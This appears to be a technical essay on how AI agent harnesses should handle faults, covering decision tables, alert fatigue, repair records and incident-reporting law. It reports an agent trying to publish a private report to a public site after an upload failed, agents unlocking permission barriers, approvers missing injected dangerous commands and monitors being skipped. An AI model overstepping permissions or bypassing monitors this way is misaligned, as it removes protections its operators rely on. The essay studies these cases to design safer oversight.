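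Alex Palcuie, who helps keep Claude running at Anthropic, has tried using it on real incidents. In a March 2026 talk, *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie says that Claude was far better than people at gathering evidence but had not replaced the engineers on call. On New Year's Eve, Palcuie asked Claude about a burst of server errors that Palcuie would otherwise have filed as an ordinary bug report. Claude traced the errors to requests containing exactly 22 images, then to about 200 accounts sending those requests, and then to some 4,000 accounts that appeared to have been set up for fraud.

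Claude was much less reliable at working out causes. When Anthropic's servers lose a cache of partly processed prompts, they have to redo the work, and the number of requests roughly doubles. Claude looked at the graph and concluded that the service needed more servers, and Palcuie had to correct it six or seven times. A written instruction can fix this mistake, but Palcuie expected Claude to confuse cause and effect in other situations too, and thought that a new colleague would believe Claude's explanation.

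This counts against Tane's proposal, which relies on the agent to recognise a problem it cannot solve. Claude had a familiar explanation and a standard remedy, so it did not treat the lost cache as a mystery. Extra servers might even have absorbed the load for a while, hiding the lost cache from everyone. Newer models may well do better, but a team can't tell whether they do from how confident the agent is.

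Palcuie also describes a "loss of truth" when unreviewed incident reports written by Claude spread through a company. The reports read well, but they tend to give only one cause and leave out history that only the staff know. A later agent may use them as evidence. Palcuie had no answer to what he called the learning problem, which is the question of what an engineer learns when Claude finds the fault and suggests a fix, the engineer approves it, and it works.

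*Claude on call*, by the engineer Sachin Malhotra, describes how another Anthropic team uses Claude as first responder for the systems that test and release the company's code. Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. Engineers review and merge the fixes it writes, but a separate agent can turn new features up or down by itself during a release.

Claude also applies written rules to decide which alerts reach a person. In Malhotra's example, Claude pages someone when the error rate stays above 2% for more than five minutes outside a known release period. Anything else goes into a file of lessons that Claude reads before later investigations. Under that rule alone, a service could have a 1.9% error rate for months without anyone being paged. People might still notice the problem in the team's daily and weekly summaries, if the summaries include it.

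Amazon's Kiro team, which makes a coding agent, separates investigating from acting more strictly. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. An agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, and the engineer on call decided what to do. Of the agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read data. Every claim it posts links to the query behind it, and only people can close a ticket or change its severity. Even so, the store of lessons that guides future investigations once filled up with raw comments from tickets.

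Anthropic and Amazon sell the tools these posts describe, and Anthropic's post reports how fast Claude responds but not how often its first diagnosis is wrong. Still, the practitioners mostly agree that agents should investigate and people should approve the changes. Under that arrangement, an engineer can usually still examine the fault and follow the evidence. But if the agent has already repaired the fault and closed the alert, the engineer has only the agent's account of what happened.

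Tane suggests that teams start with their noisiest alert, have an agent investigate it before any engineer does for two weeks, and count how often the engineer concludes something the agent did not. This is a sensible test of the agent, but it depends on engineers who still know the system well enough to disagree. If a team repeated the test a year later and found no disagreements, the count alone would not show whether the agent had improved or the engineers had lost the ability to spot its mistakes.

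## Choosing whether to stop, repair and record, or repair and call a person

The designer of a harness has to choose, for every fault that might occur, whether the agent stops, repairs the fault and records it, or repairs the fault and calls a person. Long before there were AI agents, programmers were arguing about whether software should stop or carry on after a fault, and both sides have good reasons.

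### The case for stopping

*Fail Fast* (Shore, 2004) argues that software that automatically works around errors goes wrong later in ways that are hard to explain, and recommends making programs fail immediately and visibly. A harness built this way would have stopped the invoice job at 02:01, when it could not read the memory file. The engineer would have arrived to find a clear error and the damaged file still on the disk. Because the harness wrote a blank file instead, the first symptom might be a payment to a disputed supplier weeks later, with nothing to connect it to that night.

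A related style, called offensive programming, distinguishes errors that come from outside a program, such as a full disk or a dropped connection, from errors that can happen only if the code is wrong. The program should handle outside errors, for example by retrying after a timeout, but halt on internal ones. Programmers who follow this style also remove fallback code and default values, because these can hide that the main code is broken.

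Amazon came to distrust fallback by running large services. The outage of 2001 showed that a fallback is hard to test, and AWS says it can also fail. If it works, it usually gives a worse or slower answer when something is already going wrong. It may also not run for years, so a bug can stay in it until the engineers who wrote it have forgotten how it works.

Amazon's teams prefer to make the main code more reliable, or to return an error and let the calling program handle it. They also deliver data ahead of time. For example, Amazon sends its servers login credentials that stay valid for many hours, so a short interruption in deliveries does no harm. The invoice company could do the same by downloading the day's exchange rates at midnight. If a team can't avoid a fallback, it runs the fallback as often as possible in normal operation so bugs show up early.

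Low-level code also lacks the information needed to choose a repair. *Fail Fast, Fail Often*, from the Cooperative Computing Lab at the University of Notre Dame, gives the example of a function that copies a file. A program with several servers to choose from may need the function to give up on a dead one immediately, while a program that runs for weeks may need it to keep trying. The function lacks this information about its caller, so it should report failure clearly within a time limit the caller sets. The client library in an agent system likewise has no information about whether the model will use a result to draft a note or to pay a bill.

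### The case for carrying on

An agent that stopped at every error would often fail to finish. Suppose a task takes 50 tool calls and each call has a 1% chance of failing. If any failure ends the task, about 61% of tasks finish (0.99^50). If the harness retries each failed call once, and the retry also has a 1% chance of failing, about 99.5% finish. Many faults pass by themselves, but retries help less during an overload, when the second attempt is likely to fail for the same reason as the first.

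Stopping can also do harm. An agent that stops after recording a payment but before making it leaves the accounts wrong. In some systems, a shutdown can itself cause a disaster. The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began, according to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996). Its guidance units had shut down because of an error in software that had no use after lift-off. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* therefore includes a rule that no sensor may "stop sending best-effort data", and ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* lists "no processor shutdown" among the corrections.

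The Ariane case is a weak argument for keeping the invoice agent running. A rocket in flight cannot stop safely, but the invoice agent can, because most bills can wait until morning. The case is a much better argument for keeping an agent running when it controls machinery.

AWS's current guidance for agents, *Agent monitoring, management and recovery*, favours continuing over stopping. It recommends retries for temporary errors and fallbacks for persistent ones, so that "only genuinely unrecoverable failures reach human attention". Before a fallback, the harness can try what AWS calls self-healing, such as rewriting a prompt, switching tools or rebuilding lost context. AWS considers relying on retries alone a mistake, because users then see an error whenever a fault persists.

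Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* also recommends letting software handle routine faults. It argues that a system should page an engineer only when the response requires intelligence, not when the engineer would respond mechanically.

### Where the two sides disagree

The two sides often focus on different people. Shore wants a program's maintainers to find out what went wrong, while AWS mainly wants users to get a result, so a team can often satisfy both.

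A reader complained to Shore that some software fails too fast, stopping at one missing setting and then at the next once the user fixes the first. Shore (2005) replied in *Fail Fast and User Interaction* that if users edit the settings, the program should still fail fast but have a friendlier interface, such as a tool that reports all the problems at once. For agents that recover automatically, AWS tells teams in *AGENTREL07-BP02 Enable automatic recovery from agent execution failures* to log every recovery action, including the number of retries, the method and the outcome.

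Microsoft's *AI agent design patterns* likewise recommends graceful degradation and advises designers to "surface errors instead of hiding them". The reason it gives is to let other agents and the code that coordinates them respond, so a team could follow the advice fully without any person learning of a fault.

For persistent failures, AWS's guidance for agents suggests degraded responses, cached answers or a queue for human review instead of an error. Amazon's older policy for its own services is nearly the opposite, and it is the safer default for agents that act on what they receive. Yesterday's exchange rate may be good enough for a shopper looking at a web page, but an agent may use it to make a payment. However, AWS expects its most advanced teams to test fallbacks alongside the main path, which removes one of the objections to using them.

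### A decision table

The right response depends on whether the fault is temporary, whether it produced a visible error, whether a safeguard is involved, and whether the failed call and anything the agent will do with its result can be undone.

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* lets agents take low-risk, reversible actions alone, requires them to notify an operator of medium-risk ones, and requires human approval for anything high-risk or irreversible. Kaynar and colleagues tested a monitor instructed to retry temporary faults once or twice, never to retry after a refused permission, and to retry once after receiving partial data before treating it as unavailable. The table below combines these rules and adds a row for safeguards.

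| Fault | Reversible action | Irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary, with a visible error | Retry once or twice and record it | Retry a read and record it. Before repeating a change, check whether it already happened, and stop if the check can't settle it |
| Lasting, with a visible error | Use a substitute that people approved in advance, label the result, and call a person | Stop and call a person |
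| No error, but the data may be incomplete | Withhold the data and fetch it once more. If it is still incomplete, carry on without it and call a person | Withhold the data and fetch it once more. If it is still incomplete, stop and call a person |
| A safeguard has failed, or the repair would weaken one | Stop everything the safeguard covers and call a person | Stop everything the safeguard covers and call a person |

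The harness should check for safeguards first, because a fault can fit more than one row. It should keep a record in every case.

An agent can call a person without waking them. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, a chapter on how Google runs its services, distinguishes alerts, which need immediate action, from tickets, which can wait a few days. An agent that has stopped safely at 02:01 can usually leave a ticket for the morning, so stopping can reduce the number of urgent calls.

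Suppose the invoice company automatically pays approved invoices at 06:00, before anyone arrives. An approval is then irreversible in practice, because nobody will be there to withdraw it.

| Fault | Why it belongs in its row | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The purchase-order read times out | Temporary and visible, and the call only reads data | Retry and record it |
| The memory file is unreadable | It holds the list of disputed suppliers, so it is a safeguard | Keep the damaged file, hold all approvals and leave a ticket |
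| The database returns 600 of 1,200 invoices | No error, but an independent count shows that the list is short | Fetch the list again. If it is still short, stop and leave a ticket |
| The currency service is down all night | Lasting and visible | Hold the invoices that need converting, process the rest and leave a ticket |

In the currency case, only part of the work has to stop. People often argue about stopping as if the whole agent had to stop, which makes it seem more disruptive than it is.

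Ordinary code should apply the table, because a model can misclassify a fault. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* adds that hostile text in the agent's input could cause a model to rate a dangerous request as low-risk.

People have to decide beforehand which actions count as risky, and they may not agree. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label 125 actions by coding agents, most of them deliberately hard to judge. The reviewers' agreement scored 0.52, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Real reviewers might agree more or less, but the result suggests that the categories won't always be obvious.

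### What a stop is worth

A calculation helps with cases the table doesn't settle. Suppose a stop costs $20 in staff time and delay, while continuing on bad data costs $5,000 because the company pays a bill it should have refused. Continuing then costs, on average, $5,000 times the chance that the data is bad, so stopping is cheaper when that chance exceeds $20 ÷ $5,000, or 0.4%.

| Cost of a stop | Cost of continuing on bad data | Stopping pays when the chance of bad data exceeds |
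|---|---|---|
| $20 | $5,000 | 0.4% |
| $20 | $200 | 10% |
| $400 | $5,000 | 8% |

Nobody will know *p* precisely, but a rough estimate is often enough. If a read times out and the retry returns a list whose length matches an independent count, the chance of bad data is probably far below 0.4%. If the list has half the expected entries, the chance is far above 0.4%.

The calculation assumes that stopping prevents the loss. If stopping only means that a person must approve the next step, and that person notices half of the bad cases, the threshold doubles to 0.8%.

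### Too many alarms

The main objection to calling people is that there are too few of them. A large agent system might make 10,000 repairs a day. If it sent 1% of them to a person and each took five minutes to review, those 100 cases would take more than eight hours. A company that could spare one hour a day could review only 12 repairs, or 0.12%. If each case were an incident, 100 a day would far exceed the limit of two per shift in Google's *On-Call*.

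Security teams already receive more alerts than they can investigate. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports on a survey by the Ponemon Institute in which the average organisation received 4,330 security alerts a day, had seven people to handle them, and investigated 37%. (A company that sells AI tools for security teams paid for the survey.)

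Too many alarms can also hide an important one. In 1994, lightning disrupted the Milford Haven oil refinery in Wales. For hours, operators faced an alarm every two or three seconds and failed to notice liquid building up in a vessel, which overfilled and led to an explosion. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. HSE, the British safety regulator, advises in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response and leave operators enough time to carry it out.

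*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) also reports an effect in ordinary work, among 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York whose software showed them more than a million reminders about recommended care. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

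The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and clinicians did not gradually stop responding to newly introduced reminders. The study compares clinicians with one another, so it can't prove that extra reminders caused the lower acceptance, but it suggests that a team should combine repeated alarms before trying anything more elaborate. For example, a hundred messages about one slow database could become one ticket with a count.

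The closest evidence for agents comes from a study of 1,053 paid testers, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The testers used Anthropic's coding agent, which asked them to approve commands as it worked. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

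The testers worked in a test environment, so they may have been less careful than with their own files. Anthropic also published the study to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But its figures from real use show a similar pattern. Users approve 97% of individual requests, although most of those are probably harmless. When Claude presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time. A person may therefore be more useful reviewing one substantial decision than many small ones.

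If people review less accurately as requests pile up, asking them about every action can make a system less safe. Turan simulated this with a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. When the system sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of actions. This result follows from assuming that the reviewer tires, so it doesn't show what share of actions is best to send to real people.

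How well a system chooses which work to send to people also affects how much they have to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

### Recording without interrupting

The objection applies to interrupting people, which most repairs don't require. In the example with 10,000 repairs, the harness can log all of them and send only a few to a person. The log takes up storage but doesn't interrupt anyone, and an engineer who later suspects a problem with the database can find every timeout there. Google's engineers monitor the internals of their systems partly to detect failures that retries have masked and that external monitoring would miss.

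The team running Google's Bigtable storage service received so many alerts that it often missed the problems that affected users. It temporarily relaxed its performance target and switched off email alerts, which gave engineers time to fix the underlying faults.

A record can go unread, as the log line about the memory file did. If every repair succeeds, people may have no reason to look until after the harm has happened, so the team needs another way to notice a change, such as an alarm on the number of repairs. Recording also doesn't prevent harm. A log entry about the disputed suppliers would help an investigation, but the company will already have paid them at 06:00.

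Teams may also delete the records. Google advises engineers to consider removing any measurement that no dashboard or alert uses. This keeps monitoring simple, but a count of successful repairs can seem unnecessary until someone needs it. A team that keeps such counts should put them on a dashboard or use them in an alert.

### When the safety monitor fails

Suppose the company adds a monitor that checks each approval for signs of fraud, and the monitor stops responding at 02:05. The agent is still working normally, so a harness built for availability might skip the check and carry on. The 06:00 payments would then include unchecked invoices that look the same as the others.

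The harness can safely retry the monitor as long as each approval waits for the result. If the monitor stays down, the harness should hold the approvals but let the agent continue matching invoices to purchase orders, because matching changes nothing outside the system. AWS similarly recommends that the default usually be to block the operation when a human reviewer doesn't answer in time.

Replacing a safeguard with a weaker one is harder to judge. If Anthropic's automated check blocks Claude Code three times in a row, or twenty times in a session, and Claude can't make progress, the harness goes back to asking the user for approval. In Anthropic's study, people caught far fewer dangerous commands than the automated check did. But a user who knows about the repeated blocks may read the next request more carefully than the study's testers, who had no warning. Anthropic gives no figures for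 this situation.

An agent that controls a cooling system can't simply stop when its monitor fails. Its designers need to choose a safe setting in advance, such as running the cooling at full power, and have the harness apply it and call a person immediately.

### When a long task is nearly finished

An agent has worked for six hours and has ten minutes left when a tool returns data that may be incomplete. The decision to stop should depend on how much a stop would cost now. The six hours already spent are not in themselves a reason to let the agent finish. But if the company would have to repeat the whole run, a stop might cost $400 instead of $20, and the threshold for stopping would rise from 0.4% to 8%.

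AWS recommends dividing long tasks into stages, saving each stage's output and checking it before the next stage begins. A late fault then means repeating one stage instead of the whole run. This only helps if the check can detect the fault, because saved output can contain bad data, just as a checkpoint can.

The harness should also avoid stopping in the middle of a change. If the agent has recorded a payment but not sent it, the harness should either send the payment or reverse the record, unless the fault casts doubt on the payment itself. In that case, the harness should leave the payment unsent and tell a person exactly which steps took effect.

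### When an agent can remove the barrier

In a separate test, Kaynar and colleagues let agents change file permissions on 24 tasks in which the operating system denied access to something the agent needed. DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2% because it was largely unable to use the permission.

The result gives only limited support for letting capable agents repair more, because the researchers had locked the files to create a fault. The locks protected nothing, so removing them was the right repair. The test scored whether the agent reached the correct answer, so an agent that unlocked a payroll file could have scored just as well even if someone had locked the file to keep it out.

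Before allowing such a repair, a designer has to ask what the barrier was for. The agent often can't tell, because a deliberate restriction and an accidental one can produce the same "permission denied" message. The company can decide in advance by letting the agent reset permissions only on files it created in its own working folder. AWS similarly recommends limiting standing approvals to a specific command or resource and making them easy to review and withdraw. If the company needs to keep the agent out of a file, it should set the restriction from an account the agent doesn't control.

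Some barriers produce no error message. In one of Anthropic's internal examples, Claude tried to upload a report to a company drive and the upload failed. Claude then tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do. No person or system had denied Claude permission to share the report. The report's privacy depended on where Claude stored it, so uploading it to the public site would have removed that protection.

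## Keeping the evidence before a repair and reporting what happened

The decision table requires a record in every case, but a record made too late can miss the evidence. On the invoice night, the harness logged that the memory file was unreadable and then destroyed it. A harness that repairs first and records afterwards can also crash between the two steps, leaving a repaired system and no record.

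Databases have long handled a similar problem with write-ahead logging. The database logs each intended change before making it, so that after a crash it can identify which changes were left unfinished. A harness can likewise log each repair before making it.

### Recording a repair before making it

1. The harness detects the fault and gives it an identifier.
2. It writes down the fault and the repair it is about to make, in storage that neither the agent nor the repair code can alter.
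3. It copies whatever the repair will replace, such as the damaged file, and records where the copy is.
4. It makes the repair.
5. It records the result under the same identifier, whether or not the repair worked.

The written record comes before the copy because it is small and quick to write, while copying a large sandbox can take minutes or fail. If the copy fails, the record still shows what existed. If the harness crashes during the repair, the record has no result, so an engineer can find these crashes by searching for unfinished records every morning.

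Evidence of a failure should be kept in append-only storage, where programs can add entries but cannot change or delete them. A log in the agent's working folder doesn't qualify, because an agent that can run commands can often edit any file there, and a rollback or a rebuilt sandbox can accidentally remove the log.

The record also has to reach people by a route that the fault hasn't disabled. When the gateway for Wu's assistant went down for nine hours, a filter meant to suppress nighttime notifications blocked both alert channels, including the one for emergencies. A program that checked the gateway logged a warning but alerted nobody. Wu then adopted a rule that an alert must not depend on the component that failed, and gateway alerts now use a second route. By the same reasoning, the invoice harness shouldn't store its records of database faults in the same database.

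### If the harness cannot write the record

Suppose the record store is unreachable at 02:01. There are good reasons not to repair the memory file, first because the repair would destroy the only evidence. The two faults may also share a cause, since a full disk can both cut a file short and stop a program from writing its log. And if the harness makes unrecorded repairs whenever the store is down, someone could hide a repair by taking down the store.

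The argument for repairing anyway is that an outage of the record store would otherwise stop every agent. A company with 10,000 repairs a day could have thousands of tasks fail overnight because of a fault in software that only keeps records. If that happened twice, somebody would probably turn off the requirement to save evidence before a repair.

Whether the harness makes a repair before sending a record of the failure should depend on what the repair destroys. Retrying a read destroys very little, so the harness can keep the record in a local file, retry, and send the record later. Overwriting a memory file destroys evidence, so the harness should wait or find a repair that keeps the file. Renaming the damaged file is often enough, and it usually works on a full disk because it needs almost no extra space. An agent that controls a cooling system is an exception, because it has to reach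 a safe setting even if its actions can't be recorded.

Once the store is available again, the harness should add an entry recording when it could not write, because otherwise the gap will look like a period when nothing happened.

### A record for the blank memory file

Ezell and colleagues recommend separately logging the inputs and outputs of each part of an agent system, including the parts of the harness. They also want developers to keep the state of each tool (such as the contents of a shopping cart) before, during and after the agent uses it, and any errors with their causes. A repair record needs the same kind of detail about a single event.

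Here is what the invoice harness could have written if it had kept the damaged file and held all approvals as the decision table requires.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | R-20871 |
| Detected | Tuesday 02:01:14, when the harness opened the memory file |
| Original cause | "Unexpected end of file at byte 4096", from the file reader |
| Added by higher layers | Memory loader: "could not load notes". Harness: "memory unavailable" |
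| Attempt | Third read, with the same error each time |
| What acted | Harness version 3.8. No model took part. The agent's model and its exact version were as configured |
| Side effects already made | None. The agent had only read purchase orders |
| State to be replaced | Memory file, 4,096 bytes, last changed Monday 02:10 |
| Copy | Location of the copy and its fingerprint |
| Replacement | Blank template 12, with the disputed suppliers marked "unknown" |
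| Safeguards affected | The list of disputed suppliers |
| Result | 02:01:16. Blank file in place, approvals held, ticket opened |
| Noticed by | Engineer, from the ticket, Tuesday 08:40 |

The original cause is recorded as the exact text of the lowest-level error, and each higher layer adds a line without replacing that text. In Wu's "HTTP 502" case, the alert would then have included the error about the exhausted quota.

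The model field should name the model that acted, which may differ from the configured one after a fallback. Side effects are harder to record, because an agent that crashes may not have logged its last action. If an outside service issues a receipt, such as a payment number or message ID, the harness should record that too.

A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file's contents. If someone later changes the copy, its fingerprint will no longer match. The copy can also help explain what happened to the file, which the original log line left unclear. A file that stops in the middle of a word at exactly 4,096 bytes, a common size for a block of disk storage, suggests an interrupted write. The engineer can check for that first, though tampering is still possible.

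The engineer learned of the fault 6 hours and 39 minutes after the harness detected it. But the damage could have happened at any time since Monday's last write, so the engineer may have been unaware of it for as long as 30 and a half hours. The record should keep both times, because a single figure would look exact.

### "Found nothing" and "was not allowed to look"

The template in the record marks the disputed suppliers as "unknown" so that the agent doesn't mistake a lost list for an empty one. Diagnostic tools can cause the same confusion, which was the main reason Wu's 60-day backup failure took so long to explain.

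Wu ruled out explanations ranging from the disk's format to a loose connection. One repair, to file ownership, fixed a real fault but not the one stopping the backup. Wu found this out only because the figure the repair should have improved didn't change.

macOS blocked the backup and also the tools that list open files, access rules and snapshots. The diagnosis software recorded these tools' empty results as normal, so Wu had what looked like evidence that nothing was wrong in several places that no tool had been able to check.

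Wu's tools now capture error messages separately from results and label refusals as such. Wu also credits the habit, during the investigation, of collecting a new kind of evidence each time an explanation failed instead of changing code on a guess. This habit also protects evidence, since every speculative change alters the system under investigation.

Part of Wu's audit had a similar fault. Its summary counted only checks that returned "fail". Checks that crashed returned "error", so the summary left them out, and the audit reported that all its rules held.

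A harness can avoid this by recording one of four outcomes whenever it runs a check:

- It found something.
- It looked everywhere it was supposed to and found nothing.
- Something refused it access.
- It could not finish, for example because of a timeout.

Some tools return an empty list when they are refused access to files, without reporting the refusal. A harness can catch this by placing a marker file where the tool should find it. If the tool's list leaves out the marker, the empty list doesn't show that there are no files.

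### What OpenTelemetry's agent conventions cover

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which sets standard names for AI agent data, defines spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent, invoking a workflow and executing a tool. It has no span for a retry, a fallback or any other repair. As of April 2026, the document's status was still "Development", so the names could change.

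| Needed for a repair record | In the agent conventions? |
|---|---|
| Which agent and which tool ran | Yes |
| Which model the harness requested, and which one answered | Yes, in separate fields |
| The type of error | Yes, as a short label such as "timeout" |
| The original cause, carried up through each layer | No standard field |
| Attempt number | No standard field |
| Side effects already made | No standard field |
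| What the repair replaced, and with what | No standard field |

A difference between the two model fields can reveal a fallback, but only if the fallback happens inside the request. If the harness itself sends a new request to a substitute model, both fields will contain the substitute's name.

The error field is meant for sorting and counting, so it is too short to explain anything. Prompts and replies are also missing by default. Greptime (2026), a company that sells a database for this kind of data, notes in its guide to the conventions that a team has to turn on their capture. The default is sensible for privacy, but a team that has never thought about the setting will find during its first investigation that it has the timing of every call but no prompts or replies.

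Teams can record repairs by adding their own fields and spans to OpenTelemetry data. *Data Schema for Agentic AI Application Observability* (keithchambers, 2025), one GitHub user's proposal, builds on OpenTelemetry and has separate spans for error handling and for retries. Other tools won't recognise its names automatically. OpenTelemetry has moved its AI conventions to a separate repository, according to its *Generative AI semantic conventions*, so teams should check there before inventing their own names.

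### Storage, sampling and private data

The records take little space. At 2 kilobytes each, records of 10,000 repairs a day come to about 7 gigabytes a year. Copies of replaced state can take far more. If a company rebuilds 50 sandboxes a day and each holds 2 gigabytes, full copies would take 100 gigabytes a day. Saving only the files that differ from the original image would greatly reduce this, and a team can delete most copies after a few weeks if it keeps the record and the fingerprint.

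To save money, many teams keep only a sample of their traces. If a system keeps 1% of traces at random, a fault that it repairs five times a week has about a 5% chance of appearing in any week's sample (1 − 0.99^5). Some systems instead wait until a trace is complete and keep every one that contains an error. This works better, but a call that succeeded on its second attempt, as with the invoice timeout, may not count as an error. Teams should therefore keep every repair record.

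Private data is the hardest of these problems. The invoice agent's transcripts contain bank details and employees' names, and an append-only store cannot delete them if the law later requires it. The harness can store each transcript separately, let fewer people read it, set a fixed date for its deletion, and put only its location and fingerprint in the permanent record.

Ezell and colleagues make a similar division for incident reports. The report contains redacted logs, and the developer keeps the complete ones for investigators who ask. They suggest keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it if investigators need more time. The period would be longer from the start for agents that do riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions or making purchases through a user's account.

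In 2025 Anthropic, their example, kept most inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and those that broke its usage policies for up to two years. Under some customers' agreements, it kept nothing by default. Some of Wu's failures went unnoticed for longer than 30 days, so a company can't count on its model provider still having the evidence. It needs its own copy, kept for longer than it thinks a failure could plausibly go unnoticed.

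### When a repaired failure is an incident or a near miss

Most repaired failures need only a record. A repaired failure is an incident if it caused harm, for example if the supplier who received two contradictory emails about invoice 4471 lost money by acting on the wrong one.

A repaired failure is a near miss if any of the following is true:

- A safeguard was missing while the agent was free to act.
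- Only luck or an alert person prevented harm.
- Nobody can establish what the agent had already done when the fault occurred.

By this test, the blank memory file on the original invoice night was a near miss, or an incident if the company went on to pay a disputed bill at 06:00. In the version with the filled-in record, the harness held all approvals, so the same fault needs only a ticket. The 02:00 timeout needs only a record, unless an engineer later connects it with the missing invoices.

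Code can apply the test about safeguards, so a harness could file some near-miss reports automatically. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that agents also report incidents involving other agents, since a company often cannot see what its agent does to someone else's agent. The paper adds that such a system would need to filter out spurious reports, which could otherwise make the useful ones hard to find.

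### What a report should contain

Ezell and colleagues group the causes of an agent incident into three kinds. System factors come from how people built the agent, including its training, its system prompt and its harness. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did. (The authors use the term for analysis only and do not assume that agents think as people do.)

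In one of their examples, a customer-support agent normally looks up a customer's order history, but sometimes gives generic advice when a rate limit blocks the lookup. Someone who read only the reply could easily blame the model for ignoring the history. With a record of the blocked lookup, an investigator can see that the tool was unavailable.

The report should give the exact versions of the model and the system, the tools involved and what each allowed the agent to do. It should also include settings such as the random seed, which help investigators reproduce the incident. Where a tool's documentation is public, a link to an archived copy from the time of the incident is enough. Developers should log changes to the model and the harness, because a recent update may have caused the incident. Ezell and colleagues also recommend keeping the model's written reasoning, though they warn that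 it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

A company can use its reports to explain one incident or to look for patterns across many. Finding patterns requires a common set of categories, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), which lists how to balance fixed categories with free text as an unsolved problem. For repairs, a reasonable compromise is to use fixed categories for the type of fault and the type of repair, and free text for the cause.

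Wu adds two fields to Ezell and colleagues' proposal: how long the incident was silent, and who finally noticed it. Wu considers these the most informative parts of a report on a silent failure. They show which monitoring failed, and a description of the technical cause may not. If the "noticed by" field lists "supplier" in four reports in a row, the company needs better checks on what it sends to suppliers, whatever caused the four incidents.

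### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

Wu also divides the cause of each failure into three parts. The trigger is the event that started it, the amplifier is the design flaw that let it spread, and the concealer is whatever kept people from noticing it. Wu found all three in nearly every incident, and all three were also present on the invoice night.

| | Blank memory file | Missing invoices |
|---|---|---|
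| Trigger | Something damaged the file | The database was overloaded |
| Amplifier | The harness replaces any unreadable memory file with a blank one | The harness accepts a list of any length as complete |
| Concealer | The only sign was a log line that nobody read | The database returned a success code, and the report read "complete" |

Adding capacity to the database would remove one trigger, but the next overload, network fault or software bug could cut the list short again. Wu argues that a team can never remove every trigger, whereas amplifiers and concealers are limited in number and under the team's control. Every failure that recurred in Wu's system did so after a repair that dealt only with the trigger.

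In one case, a script failed because it did not import a standard library, and someone fixed that script. Two days later, an automated tool made the same mistake while adding a new check to eight other scripts. A safety mechanism in each script caught the error and skipped the new check, so all the tests passed.

Another investigator might classify the factors differently. A misleading success code, for example, can be both an amplifier and a concealer, and a report can list it under both with little harm. The division is useful mainly because it makes the writer look for a concealer, which an ordinary search for the cause can miss once the fault is fixed.

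Wu's rules require this analysis before anyone changes the code, along with a timeline and a diagram of how the fault spread. One reason is that a coding agent can very quickly match a symptom to a plausible fix. In one case, there were five successive fixes before anyone realized that copying a single file would have solved the problem.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The legal duties to report start from harm, or something close to it, so they cover few repaired failures.

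| Law | Who has to report | Deadline after learning of the incident | Status in December 2026 | Does a harmless repaired failure count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days, or 10 after a death, or 2 for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure | Applies on paper, but probably to no system yet | No |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest AI models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force | No |
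| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest AI models | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Probably not |

All these deadlines run from when the company learns of the incident (in New York, a reasonable belief that one has occurred is enough). A company that doesn't notice a failure for two months therefore hasn't missed any of them.

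The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to automatically log events that help identify risks. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act doesn't require a record of every repair, but a repair that disabled a safeguard would be hard to leave out of these logs.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software used in hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act doesn't list matching supplier invoices as a high-risk use, so the invoice company probably won't have these duties even then.

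**Serious incidents under the EU AI Act.** The new regulation did not postpone the duty to report serious incidents, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm Pinsent Masons nevertheless lists incident reporting among the duties of the postponed high-risk regime. The text gives some support to that view, because the rules that define a high-risk system are postponed and the amended Act exempts systems in use before the new dates unless their design later changes significantly. A provider would have a good argument that it has nothing to report under Article 73 yet, but the regulation doesn't say so expressly.

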